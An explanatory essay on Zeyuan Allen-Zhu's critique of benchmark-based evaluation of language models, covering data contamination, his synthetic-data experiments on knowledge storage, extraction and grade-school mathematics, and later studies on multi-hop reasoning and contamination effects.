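# Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's critique of benchmark-based evaluation of language models

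## What Allen-Zhu objects to in benchmark scores

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu is a machine-learning theorist and the main author of the "Physics of Language Models" series of papers. He studied physics at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at MIT in 2015 and was later a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he worked on algorithms and optimisation. According to his Yale FDS speaker biography, he then worked at Microsoft Research in Redmond and later joined FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. He signed the newest paper in the series as "Allen-Zhu Research", though he ran its experiments at FAIR.

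A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, usually from the web, to produce a base model. They may then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on a particular task, such as answering questions. People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU is a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems.

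Allen-Zhu thinks a good benchmark score cannot show what a model has learned if the model was trained on internet text whose exact contents the evaluator does not know.

### The argument

The clearest version is in a paper about facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, ask what it means when a model correctly names the city where Abraham Lincoln was born. Perhaps the model read a biography of Lincoln and got the answer from there. This is knowledge extraction: answering a question about a fact that the training text stated in another form. But perhaps the model met the question itself during training and memorised the reply. That would be data contamination, the presence in training data of test questions or of close equivalents. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

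1. A correct answer is evidence of an ability only if one can rule out the other explanations for it.
2. One such explanation is that the model met the question, or a close equivalent, in training.
3. To rule that out, an evaluator has to know what was in the training data, and for an internet-trained model the evaluator does not know.
4. Deleting the test questions from the data and retraining would not be enough, because paraphrases, translations and ungrammatical versions would remain.
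5. So a high score from an internet-trained model does not establish the ability.

Step 4 comes from a footnote, but much of the argument depends on it. Allen-Zhu and Li give as examples "Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?", a more complex question in French, and the ungrammatical "Where Abraham Lincoln birth in?". A search for the original wording misses all of these, and a filter loose enough to catch them would probably delete biographies of Lincoln too. Allen-Zhu gives a similar example about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on the project page for the series, which was written in about July 2024 and was still online in January 2026. If somebody posts a French translation of GPQA online, a model later trained on web data can learn the answers, and a search for the English questions won't detect this.

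Step 1 seems too strong, since evidence comes in degrees. How strongly a correct answer supports extraction depends on how much likelier that answer is if the model extracts facts than if it memorised the question. For Lincoln's birthplace, both probabilities are close to 1, so a correct answer is almost no evidence either way. For an obscure person who has never featured in a quiz, a correct answer would favour extraction even in an internet-trained model. The objection also applies only to correct answers, because contamination cannot explain why a model fails a question. Allen-Zhu uses this himself when he supports a finding from his small models with GPT-4's near-chance answers about celebrities' birth months, as the blog post *Physics of Language Models* (2024) recounts.

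Step 3 does not hold for every model, because some web corpora are public. Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models on one of them, Nemotron-CC, for *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*. An evaluator can search a public corpus, but step 4 applies equally there, so keeping a corpus secret worsens the problem but does not cause it.

His other objections would stand even if no question had leaked. On the project page, he asks whether a rise in a model's GSM8K score means that its English improved or its mathematics did. A word problem needs both, and the score is a single number. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) makes the same complaint about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Natural text is "skills-mixed", and a model can reach a low loss early by memorising quickly and still do poorly on complex reasoning.

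Then there is the question of what the size of a score means. On a test of world knowledge, another of his examples, LLaMA2-70B gets 63.6% and LLaMA2-7B gets 48.9%. The larger model has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a score 30% higher. Does it know 30% more? The percentages can't settle this, because they depend on how obscure the questions happen to be. With invented facts one can count instead. A birth date that the experimenter draws at random from 200 years of twelve 28-day months has 67,200 possible values, so a model that has learned it has stored log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. Counting this way, the series arrives at a capacity of roughly 2 bits per parameter when the model meets each fact about a thousand times, as *Physics of Language Models* summarises it. If that rule extends to models of LLaMA's size, the capacities are about 14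 billion and 140 billion bits, a factor of ten that the test scores give no hint of. (Capacity is an upper limit, of course, and neither model need have filled it.)

His last example is a model that solves every olympiad geometry problem by Wu's method plus brute-force search. Wu's method turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and works through them mechanically. Such a model would get full marks, and from the marks alone, no one could tell it apart from a model that reasons its way to a proof.

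### Writing the training data instead

Allen-Zhu's alternative is to make the training data himself. In the abstract of *Physics of Language Models*, his July 2024 tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, he divides "intelligence" into dimensions such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, and proposes synthetic data for each. He explicitly contrasts this approach with benchmarking. His aim is to find "universal laws of all LLMs, not just a specific version like GPT/Llama".

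The experimenter typically picks a dimension, such as stored knowledge, and writes a program that generates text for it, such as biographies of fictional people. He trains a small model from scratch on this text, often with about 100 million parameters. Then he changes one thing, perhaps the number of wordings in which each fact appears, and trains another model. In this controlled setting, he knows every sentence in the training data, so he can be sure that no test question slipped in, even in translation. This lets him run an out-of-distribution test, which uses kinds of cases he deliberately kept out of training, such as longer problems or people about whom the training data contained no questions. He also uses probing, which means training a simple classifier on the model's internal states to find what information they hold. For instance, a probe can detect whether a model given only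 a person's name already represents that person's employer.

Mano, a task from Part 4.1, shows how much he strips away. The model sees arithmetic expressions over the numbers 0 to 22 and has to compute the result modulo 23, which is the remainder after division by 23. An expression with three operations might stand for (a × b) + (c − d). The model has to memorise the results of single operations, which fill tables of 23 by 23 entries, and combining them takes reasoning. The task therefore tests knowledge manipulation, which means answering a question that requires a step of reasoning on a stored fact, such as whether somebody's birth year is odd. The experimenter sets the difficulty by capping the number of operations at 10, 13 or 16.

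The model has to answer Mano directly, without first writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Allen-Zhu applies this rule generally to his tasks in Part 4.1, arguing that only internal steps reflect the strength of an architecture. The rule is reasonable for comparing architectures, but it makes the experiments somewhat unlike the normal use of current reasoning models, which routinely write out long chains of thought.

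Small models also make it practical to repeat training runs. By Allen-Zhu's figures, one synthetic run takes between 10 and 128 GPU-hours, while pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (word pieces) takes about 40,000 on a faster chip. Repetition matters because scores vary between runs that differ only in random initialisation or data order, and this variation, called seed noise, can be as large as the effect a researcher is looking for.

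Allen-Zhu explains the approach with comparisons from other sciences. He likens research on internet-trained models to the study of animal behaviour, where a researcher can describe what an animal does in great detail without having controlled anything that shaped it. He also cites Tycho Brahe, who spent decades recording the planets' positions, and Johannes Kepler, who found in those records laws that hold for every planet. Part 4.1 compares the approach to frictionless planes, vacuum chambers and Galileo's experiment at the tower of Pisa, idealised settings that remove whatever hides a simple law. Bubeck similarly proposed, in *Physics of AI*, a talk at Microsoft Research, to study deep learning through controlled experiments followed by toy mathematical models.

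These comparisons don't all support the same conclusion. Brahe and Kepler couldn't experiment on planets, but their work still produced laws of planetary motion, so observation without control can work if the records are precise and the system is simple enough. Web-trained language models don't obviously meet those conditions. The frictionless plane is closer to what Allen-Zhu does, but physicists can add friction back as an extra force, and nobody has a similar correction for web text. Each law found with invented biographies therefore has to be checked separately in models trained on much of the web.

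The table lists the papers by number, which follows subject, not date. Allen-Zhu wrote Parts 1 and 3 with Yuanzhi Li, Part 2 with Li, Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu, and Part 4 alone.

| Part | Date | Question | What the experimenter controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2023 | How do models learn nested language structure? | The grammar that generates all the text |
| 2.1 | July 2024 | Do models reason through grade-school mathematics or recall solution templates? | The number of operations and how quantities depend on each other |
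| 2.2 | August 2024 | Can models learn to correct their own mistakes? | How often training solutions contain a mistake and its correction |
| 3.1 | September 2023 | When can a model answer questions about facts it has read? | How many versions of each biography it reads, and whose questions it sees |
| 3.2 | September 2023 | Can it reason on stored facts? | Whether the facts are extractable, and whether it writes out steps |
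| 3.3 | April 2024 | How much knowledge fits in a model? | The number of facts, the exposures per fact and the share of junk text |
| 4.1 | May 2025 | Which architectures learn which skills? | Five synthetic tasks of adjustable difficulty |
| 4.2 | November 2026 (manuscript dated December 2025) | Do the results of Part 4.1 hold in larger models? | Architecture, with the same web text for every model |

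In *Physics of Language Models: Part 1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on strings from artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that nest phrases inside phrases. They found that the models' internal states encode how the rules built each string. Unlike the models in the other parts, those in Part 4.2 learn from real web text, and the experimenter controls only which text they share.

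### Choosing a model and explaining one

Allen-Zhu accepts benchmarks as useful but objects that they hide weaknesses. He writes on the project page that "Benchmarks are great, but...", and Part 4.2 is largely about those weaknesses. Linear models compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer keeps every token available. In Part 4.2, linear models do well on standard tests but poorly at retrieving facts from a short text. Nearly all the models, including Transformers, are close to guessing on two-hop questions, which require linking two stated facts. Allen-Zhu still writes of the linear models' benchmark results, "We do not dispute these scores", and he measures the benefit of his own architectural change in MMLU points.

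There is no inconsistency in that. The models he compares read the same data in the same order, so if an MMLU question had leaked into the corpus, it leaked to all of them. A difference in score then needs some other explanation. (A design that memorises better could still profit more from a leak, so the control isn't perfect.)

Allen-Zhu's objection matters most when a benchmark score is used to explain an ability or to predict whether the next model will have it. The project page, in the passage that *Physics of Language Models* repeats, is about questions of this sort. When GPT-4 gets something simple wrong, is the fault peculiar to GPT-4, or did it train too little, and will GPT-6 and Llama-5 have the same trouble? GPT-4's score does not help answer any of these questions. The objection matters less to a company that wants a model to answer its customers' questions. The company needs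 to know how often the model will be right, and if the test resembles what customers ask, it makes little difference whether the model extracted its facts or had seen the questions before.

The benchmark may still overstate how well the model will answer the company's customers, because their questions are less likely to be on the web than those of a famous benchmark. Rankings can also mislead when no test questions have leaked into the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe developers who use their knowledge of the evaluation tasks when training a model. They do not call this malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models and claims about emergent abilities, which appear only in larger models. Such training may suit a buyer who wants the model for the tested task, but for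 other uses the ranking partly reflects how much each model was trained for the test.

The more common response to contamination is to write new questions, or to keep the questions secret. *PHYBench* consists of 500 original physics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 36.9%, while human experts scored 61.9%. *ABench-Physics* (2025) has 400 fixed problems and another 100 that a program varies. Models had particular difficulty with the variants, which is roughly what one would expect if some of their success came from remembering problems.

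Fresh questions are a better remedy than Allen-Zhu's method for choosing a model, because they test the product itself, while his method trains a different model from scratch. They are less useful for explaining why a model fails. A problem with new numbers can often be solved by the old method, so a model that has memorised the method may still pass. Under the broad definition of contamination, such a variant is also a close equivalent of the original. Entirely new problems avoid this as long as they stay off the web, but a score of 36.9% on them still combines reading, physics and algebra. It doesn't show which skill the model lacked or what training data would have helped.

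## Factual knowledge: extracted from text or seen as a question

A model that correctly names Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography or seen the question in its training data. In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this ambiguity by generating 100,000 fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Their program drew the attributes independently at random, except that the city of work follows from the employer. It then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

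They pretrained a small model (124 million parameters, GPT-2 design) on everyone's biography, then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in one half of the group, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They tested it on the same six questions about the other half. Its training had included these people's biographies but no questions about them, so any correct answer that wasn't a lucky guess had to come from the biography.

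### The same facts, opposite scores

The model memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text before an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the test half correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, where it scored 33%. The biographies always gave the birth date straight after the name.

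A model of 682 million parameters that read each biography 1,350 times did no better, whatever fine-tuning settings Allen-Zhu and Li tried. Changing the text did help:

| What the model read about each person | Correct answers about the test half |
| --- | --- |
| One biography | 9.7% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in shuffled order | 96.6% |
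| One biography, with questions about half the people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li explained most of the gap by probing for the person's attributes at several points in each biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe found the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "whoever was born on this date in this city and studied this subject works at Meta". It needed all the preceding details to recall the employer, and a question supplies only the name. When the model had seen five wordings of each biography with the sentences shuffled, the probe could find all six attributes as soon as the name had appeared.

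When questions were mixed into pretraining, the model first learned the answers to the questions it saw, then the biographies of the same people, and only later applied the connection between the two to other people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. They used four questions for every biography, a much higher proportion than on the web.

Two models can therefore memorise the same facts equally well and score 87 points apart on a benchmark because of how their training text was written. A low score on a knowledge test doesn't show that the facts are missing. This effect lowers scores, whereas contamination raises them, and an evaluator who can't see the training data can't correct for either.

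It's less clear how much this matters for commercial models. The web repeats well-known facts in hundreds of wordings, so the effect should mostly hit obscure ones. Even there it may be weaker than the 9.7% suggests, because when Allen-Zhu and Li trained on many varied biographies of some people, accuracy also rose for people who had only one. But they cite a later study by Jiang and colleagues that confirmed the basic result with a pretrained Llama-7B, so it isn't limited to models trained only on invented biographies.

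### "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?"

Extraction is the easy case, since the answer stands somewhere in the text. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li turn to knowledge manipulation, and they list five explanations for a model's answer to the question about Biden, who was born in 1942:

- **A:** The model knows that Biden was born in 1942 and that 1942 is even, and it combines the two.
- **B:** It met this question, or an equivalent one, in training.
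- **C:** It doesn't know when Biden was born.
- **D:** It doesn't know what "odd" means.
- **E:** It knows both things but can't combine them.

A and B produce a right answer, and C, D and E a wrong one. (The paper's figure misprints the birth year as 1946, which doesn't change the answer.) The list leaves out guessing, which gets a yes/no question right half the time, so one needs to average results over many people.

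Experiments on invented people can test separately whether a model can answer a question by reasoning from a fact it knows. Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could already recall nearly everyone's birth date, which rules out missing knowledge as the reason for failure. They fine-tuned them on questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" about some people, which should have taught them the task, and tested them on others, so the models could not have memorized the answers. After 10,000 training examples, the model was right 75.9% of the time, on a task that only requires sorting twelve months into two groups. When it wrote down the month first, it scored 94.2%.

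Allen-Zhu and Li use the word "fail" for this, which is a strong word because accuracy without the written month reached 95.3% with 50,000 examples. The model can learn the task, but very inefficiently. Results were worse for college majors, which they assigned arbitrary "luckiness" scores from 0 to 99. They say that ranking two people's majors barely beats guessing even after 2.5 million examples, but their results for a larger model show about 70%, against 50.5% for guessing. Accuracy at subtracting one score from the other did stay at chance, at 1.2% after 2.5 million examples. The same model got 78.9% when it wrote down the two majors first.

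They also tested inverse search, or identifying a person from their attributes. However many wordings the training text included, the small models scored close to zero unless some of that text put the attributes before the name.

### What GPT-4's failures show

In the summer of 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 similar questions about 4,779 celebrities from Wikipedia, chosen because GPT-3.5 could correctly give their birth dates. GPT-4 recalled 99% of the dates. When it had to answer only yes or no to whether the person was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 0.7 percentage points, so this result is indistinguishable from random guessing.

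Contamination can't explain a failure, so the 50.7% is decent evidence about GPT-4 even though nobody outside OpenAI knows what it was trained on. A score of 95% would have been weaker evidence. The 50.7% doesn't identify the cause of the failure, however. The 99% recall rules out C, but Allen-Zhu and Li concede in a footnote that they can't rule out D, because they don't know how many relevant examples were in GPT-4's training data. D looks unlikely, though, because their other results show that GPT-4 could determine whether the sum of two small numbers is even without writing down the sum.

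On inverse search, GPT-4 scored 42% at naming the celebrities from their birth date, birth city and occupation, with half credit for getting only the first or last name. The small models scored near zero. A plausible reason for the gap is that GPT-4 trained on text that puts the birthday before the name, since many web pages list people under their birthdays, but this can't be checked without the training data. Novels offer fewer such clues, and GPT-4 could supply the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

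One of the GPT-4 results counts against the view that successes are uninformative. GPT-4 was right 81.6% of the time when asked whether one random celebrity was born earlier than another, again answering only yes or no. There are about 11.4 million possible pairs among 4,779 people, and the web can't contain questions about more than a small fraction of them. Roughly knowing when each person lived is probably enough for most pairs (accuracy fell to 52.3% for people born between 1900 and 1910), but comparing two eras is still a step of reasoning on stored facts.

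### Is the weakness inherent?

Allen-Zhu and Li call these weaknesses "inherent to language models" in the abstract of Part 3.2. In the ICLR 2025 version, they add that the weaknesses are "not easily overcome by scaling" and report that their counterexamples still worked on GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

The controlled experiments can't support a conclusion that strong. The largest model was 5.5 times the size of the smallest, and all the models were trained only on biographies and questions about biographies. A commercial model is hundreds or thousands of times larger and has been trained on many other examples of one fact being applied to another. If the small models' problem is that they need too many examples, more data might well fix it.

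Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested larger models on invented facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and two others on statements about fictional people, such as whom Russ married and where his wife was born, then asked for the birth city of Russ's spouse. The models recalled each fact and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they didn't. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li. But Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly when only the first fact was invented ("Kevin's favorite programming language is Python") and it knew the second from pretraining. Contamination can't explain those correct answers, because the first fact was invented for the experiment.

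Balesni and colleagues conclude that researchers should beware of spurious failures as well as spurious successes. This is probably the most serious problem for the argument from small models, because an artificial set-up can produce a failure even though contamination can't.

Results also depend on which facts are tested. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) tested whether models could link two facts, leaving out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models succeeded 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, and 5% when it was a year. Birth years and months may therefore be among the hardest cases.

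Newer models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) generated questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). The model had to reply immediately with only the answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the model more room to compute but contains no reasoning. Without the count, it scored 46% and 18%.

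Contamination seems unlikely to explain this result. Gemini was certainly trained on the separate facts, but hardly anyone would have posted these combinations. Greenblatt also chose templates for which always giving the most common answer scores below 5%. Hidden reasoning could have inflated the results, because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off and Greenblatt had to suppress it with a workaround. Greenblatt puts the chance that it seriously inflated them at a bit under 10%.

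A second test by Greenblatt shows how to handle a question that may have leaked. A public prediction market opened in January 2023 on whether models would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right 128 times out of 128, but that is little evidence of the ability on its own, because the question had been online for three years. On new sums of the same kind, they scored 85.7% and 89.0%. Adding two recalled numbers is close to what Part 3.2 calls knowledge manipulation.

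In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), Subramani suspected that contamination explained Astra's high scores on mathematics without written steps, and wrote 24 new prompts to check. One chain of questions starts from an airport and ends at a chemical element. Astra answered correctly every time when the prompt named the city that the airport serves, 70% of the time when it had to find the city from a river, and 20% of the time when it had to find the river from Einstein's birthplace. One would expect accuracy to drop as steps are added if the model works through them, but not if it remembers the answer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the shortest version and 0% on the longest.

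This doesn't quite refute the claim about scaling. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra has a looped design, which runs text through the same layers more than once. Subramani suspects this gives the model more chances to look up a fact after finding the previous one. If so, Astra improved because OpenAI changed the architecture, roughly the kind of remedy Allen-Zhu and Li called for. Greenblatt's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effects of data or training methods.

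Still, "inherent to language models" is too strong, because current models can combine stored facts without writing out the steps, though much less reliably than when they write them out. Neither Greenblatt nor Subramani repeated the birth-month test or tried inverse search, so their later results don't change those findings in Part 3.2. Their results do weaken the general argument against benchmarks, because an evaluator who combines facts in ways nobody has written down can make contamination very unlikely without knowing the training data.

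### Counting bits instead of points

New questions don't help with the other complaint, that percentages are a poor measure of how much a model knows. In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li replace the percentage with a count of stored bits. If P is the number of parameters and N the number of invented people, a model's capacity ratio is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes (about 2 × 10¹⁴). The losses p₁ and p₂ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the attributes. They cover only the words that carry facts, since predicting a stock phrase correctly doesn't show knowledge about anyone.

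A model that knows every attribute has p₂ = 0 and is credited with log₂(S₀), or 47.6 bits, per person. A model that assigns equal probability to every combination of attributes has p₂ = ln(S₀) and is credited with 0 bits, while partial knowledge earns partial credit. With 10 million people, each name adds another 4 bits, so a perfect model has stored about 516 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes roughly 260 million parameters.

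The figure of 2 comes from GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Their best ratios were between 2 and 2.3, regardless of depth or width. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the best ratio was about 1. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made no difference, but cutting it to 4 bits lowered the ratio to 0.7.

If a model learns the most common facts first, and quiz questions favour common facts, then a model with ten times the knowledge could easily score only 15 points higher. The modest gap in scores is therefore not evidence against a tenfold gap in capacity, which resolves part of the LLaMA2 puzzle.

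Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model's capacity to store useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Real web text varies in how much of it is junk and in whether the useful text is marked, so one can't infer how much knowledge LLaMA2 has stored from its parameter count.

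Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it. Models trained on a single fixed biography of each person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, yet they can hardly answer questions about what they memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li checked separately that the facts can be extracted when the wording of the biographies varies. The bit count measures storage better than a quiz score does, but the quiz score better reflects the answers a user gets.

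Later estimates of the constant differ. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens, measured how far the trained models could compress them, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. A higher figure isn't surprising, because random strings have no names to look up and no grammar to learn, and the estimate counts everything the model retains, whether or not a question could retrieve it. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

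All three experiments found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the constant evidently depends on what the model stores and how it is trained. This matters to anyone who uses the constant to estimate a model's size from the facts it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which does this for closed models, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The tenfold difference between the two LLaMA2 models holds for any constant, as long as it is the same for both. But Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that a 7B model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks depends on the constant, because they put that knowledge at under 14 billion bits, which is exactly what 7 billion parameters hold at 2 bits each.

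## Grade-school mathematics: reasoning or remembered problems

Changing the numbers in a word problem doesn't rule out memorisation. A model may have memorised the solution template, which is the sequence of steps without the numbers and names, and only fill in the new ones.

In Part 2.1, Allen-Zhu, Ye, Xu and Li test whether language models can do grade-school mathematics other than by remembering problems. They give two reasons for not fine-tuning an existing model on GSM8K, which would have been easier. First, the model's pretraining data may include GSM8K or near-copies of it. Second, GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, too few to train a model from scratch. Other researchers have used GPT-4 to write more problems of the same kind, but these may well follow the same few thousand templates.

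### How iGSM builds a problem

Allen-Zhu and his coauthors wrote iGSM, a program that generates an unlimited supply of problems. It first picks some nested objects, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks. It then makes each quantity (say, the number of school daypacks in each film studio) depend on up to four others, on a random number, or on both. These dependencies form a loop-free dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to the ones that depend on it. The program writes one English sentence per quantity, shuffles the sentences and asks for one of the totals. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers stay small and the model can't fail merely because it is bad at long multiplication.

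In one of the easy examples, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios. How many backpacks does Central High have?

- Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23.
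- School daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which is 9.
- Backpacks in each film studio: 9 + 13 = 22.
- Backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 154, which is 16.

The last two steps are not in the problem. The model must have learned that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, and that a school's total is the number of studios times the number of backpacks in each. It must also ignore two sentences about another school. This solution counts as seven operations, because writing down the 17 and writing down the 13 each count as one.

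For the hard version, Allen-Zhu and his co-authors trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on problems of up to 21 operations. They split the training and test problems by template, using a hash function that gives each template a fixed number. Templates whose number leaves a remainder below 17 when divided by 23 went into training, and the rest into the test, so no template could appear in both.

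Separating training and test templates by hash value is a fairly weak guarantee on its own. Two templates that differ in one step out of twenty get unrelated hash values, so a near-copy of a test template may well be in the training data. The researchers also guarded against this by testing the model on problems of 28 to 32 operations, longer than any it had trained on. The model couldn't have stored all the templates either, because there are at least 90 trillion of them at 21 operations and it has only about 100 million parameters.

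The model solved about 99% of new problems with 21 operations. At 32 operations, it solved 83% when the question came after the problem and 85% when it came before. A solution counted only if every step was right. Little of the drop is explained by longer solutions having more chances for error. If the model had kept the error rate per operation it had at 21 operations, it would still have solved about 99% of the problems with 32. The skill therefore extends past the training data but is noticeably weaker there.

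The model's correct solutions almost never included an unneeded step, even at 32 operations. The model must therefore work out which quantities it needs before it starts writing, and probing supports this. A probe of the model's internal state at the end of the question could tell whether the answer required a given quantity with 99.6% accuracy at 21 operations and 95.5% at 32. The internal states also recorded which quantities depend on which others, including quantities that the solution never uses. A model that only recalled templates would probably have no use for that information.

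Depth mattered more than size. These are the scores when the question comes last:

| Layers | Relative size | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 71.7% | 46.3% | 27.3% |
| 12 | 1 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 87.4% |

Part 3.3, by contrast, found that depth made no difference to storing facts. An experimenter who looked only at the pretraining loss of internet-trained models might miss the effect of depth on mathematics, because mathematics is a tiny fraction of web text. Allen-Zhu and his co-authors add that a model would need less depth if its training solutions spelled out the planning ("to get X I need Y, so compute Y first"). Current reasoning models write out such plans, so the finding may matter less for them.

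A small Transformer can learn to plan and solve word problems that it can't have memorised. It doesn't follow that any given commercial model got its GSM8K score this way, and the authors say they don't want to overstate how far their findings apply to models like GPT-4. With 90 trillion templates, as in iGSM, recall is hopeless and only a general method reduces the training loss. But if a few thousand templates keep recurring in web text, recall may work well enough, and the iGSM experiments can't show whether a model learns recall or a general method when both are available.

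*Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* gives two replies to the objection that iGSM is very unlike real training data. The first is that after five solved examples, GPT-4o got only 15 of 30 problems with 11 operations right, on an easier version where guessing gets about 30%. Allen-Zhu and his coauthors therefore expect developers to train later models on synthetic mathematics, perhaps on iGSM problems that another model has rewritten in natural English. That is a reason to train on iGSM, but it doesn't show that existing scores came from reasoning. The second reply is more relevant. GPT-4 and GPT-4o make the same kinds of mistakes as the small models, such as calculating things the answer doesn't need or trying to calculate something too early. This is some evidence of a shared process, though quite different processes could produce such mistakes.

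### How much contamination raises scores

The case for training from scratch is weaker if contamination is small in practice. Part 2.1 supports the worry that GSM8K has leaked by citing a study that found a fairly mild effect. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. The match was close. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. A model that does worse on GSM1k has therefore probably been fitted to GSM8K in some way.

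The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models lost some accuracy, while the leading models of the time (GPT, Claude and Gemini) lost little or none. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

Leaked questions don't fully explain the drops. Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between the drop in a model's score and how readily it could generate the GSM8K test questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Its developers may have trained it on similar data, or picked the version that scored best on GSM8K.

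But GSM1k can't rule out remembered templates, the subject of Part 2.1. Its annotators saw three GSM8K problems before writing their own, and they used the same four operations and similar numbers of steps, so many of their problems probably share a template with a GSM8K problem.

Exposure to a benchmark doesn't always help a model. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on whole benchmarks with their scores on the questions that didn't overlap with the training data. On GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, they found that overlap helped Llama 1 models but not Pythia models, whose training data also overlapped with the questions. They still concluded that several developers had underestimated the effect of contamination on their own models' scores.

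In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the score. The score rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached the maximum with the most copies. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model never scored above 0.04%, no matter how many copies it had been trained on.

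This seems to count against Allen-Zhu's example of a French translation of GPQA, because a model that can't use a memorised problem once it is reworded in English is unlikely to use it in translation. But these models were too small to solve MATH problems without memorising them, and they were trained on only one wording of each problem. In Part 3.1, models trained on a single wording of a fact could also rarely use it to answer questions, and training on varied wordings fixed that. A large model trained on several versions of a problem could behave quite differently.

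Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test questions. A semantic duplicate poses the same task in different words or supplies the idea needed to solve it. The researchers searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. This supports Allen-Zhu's claim that deleting the test questions isn't enough.

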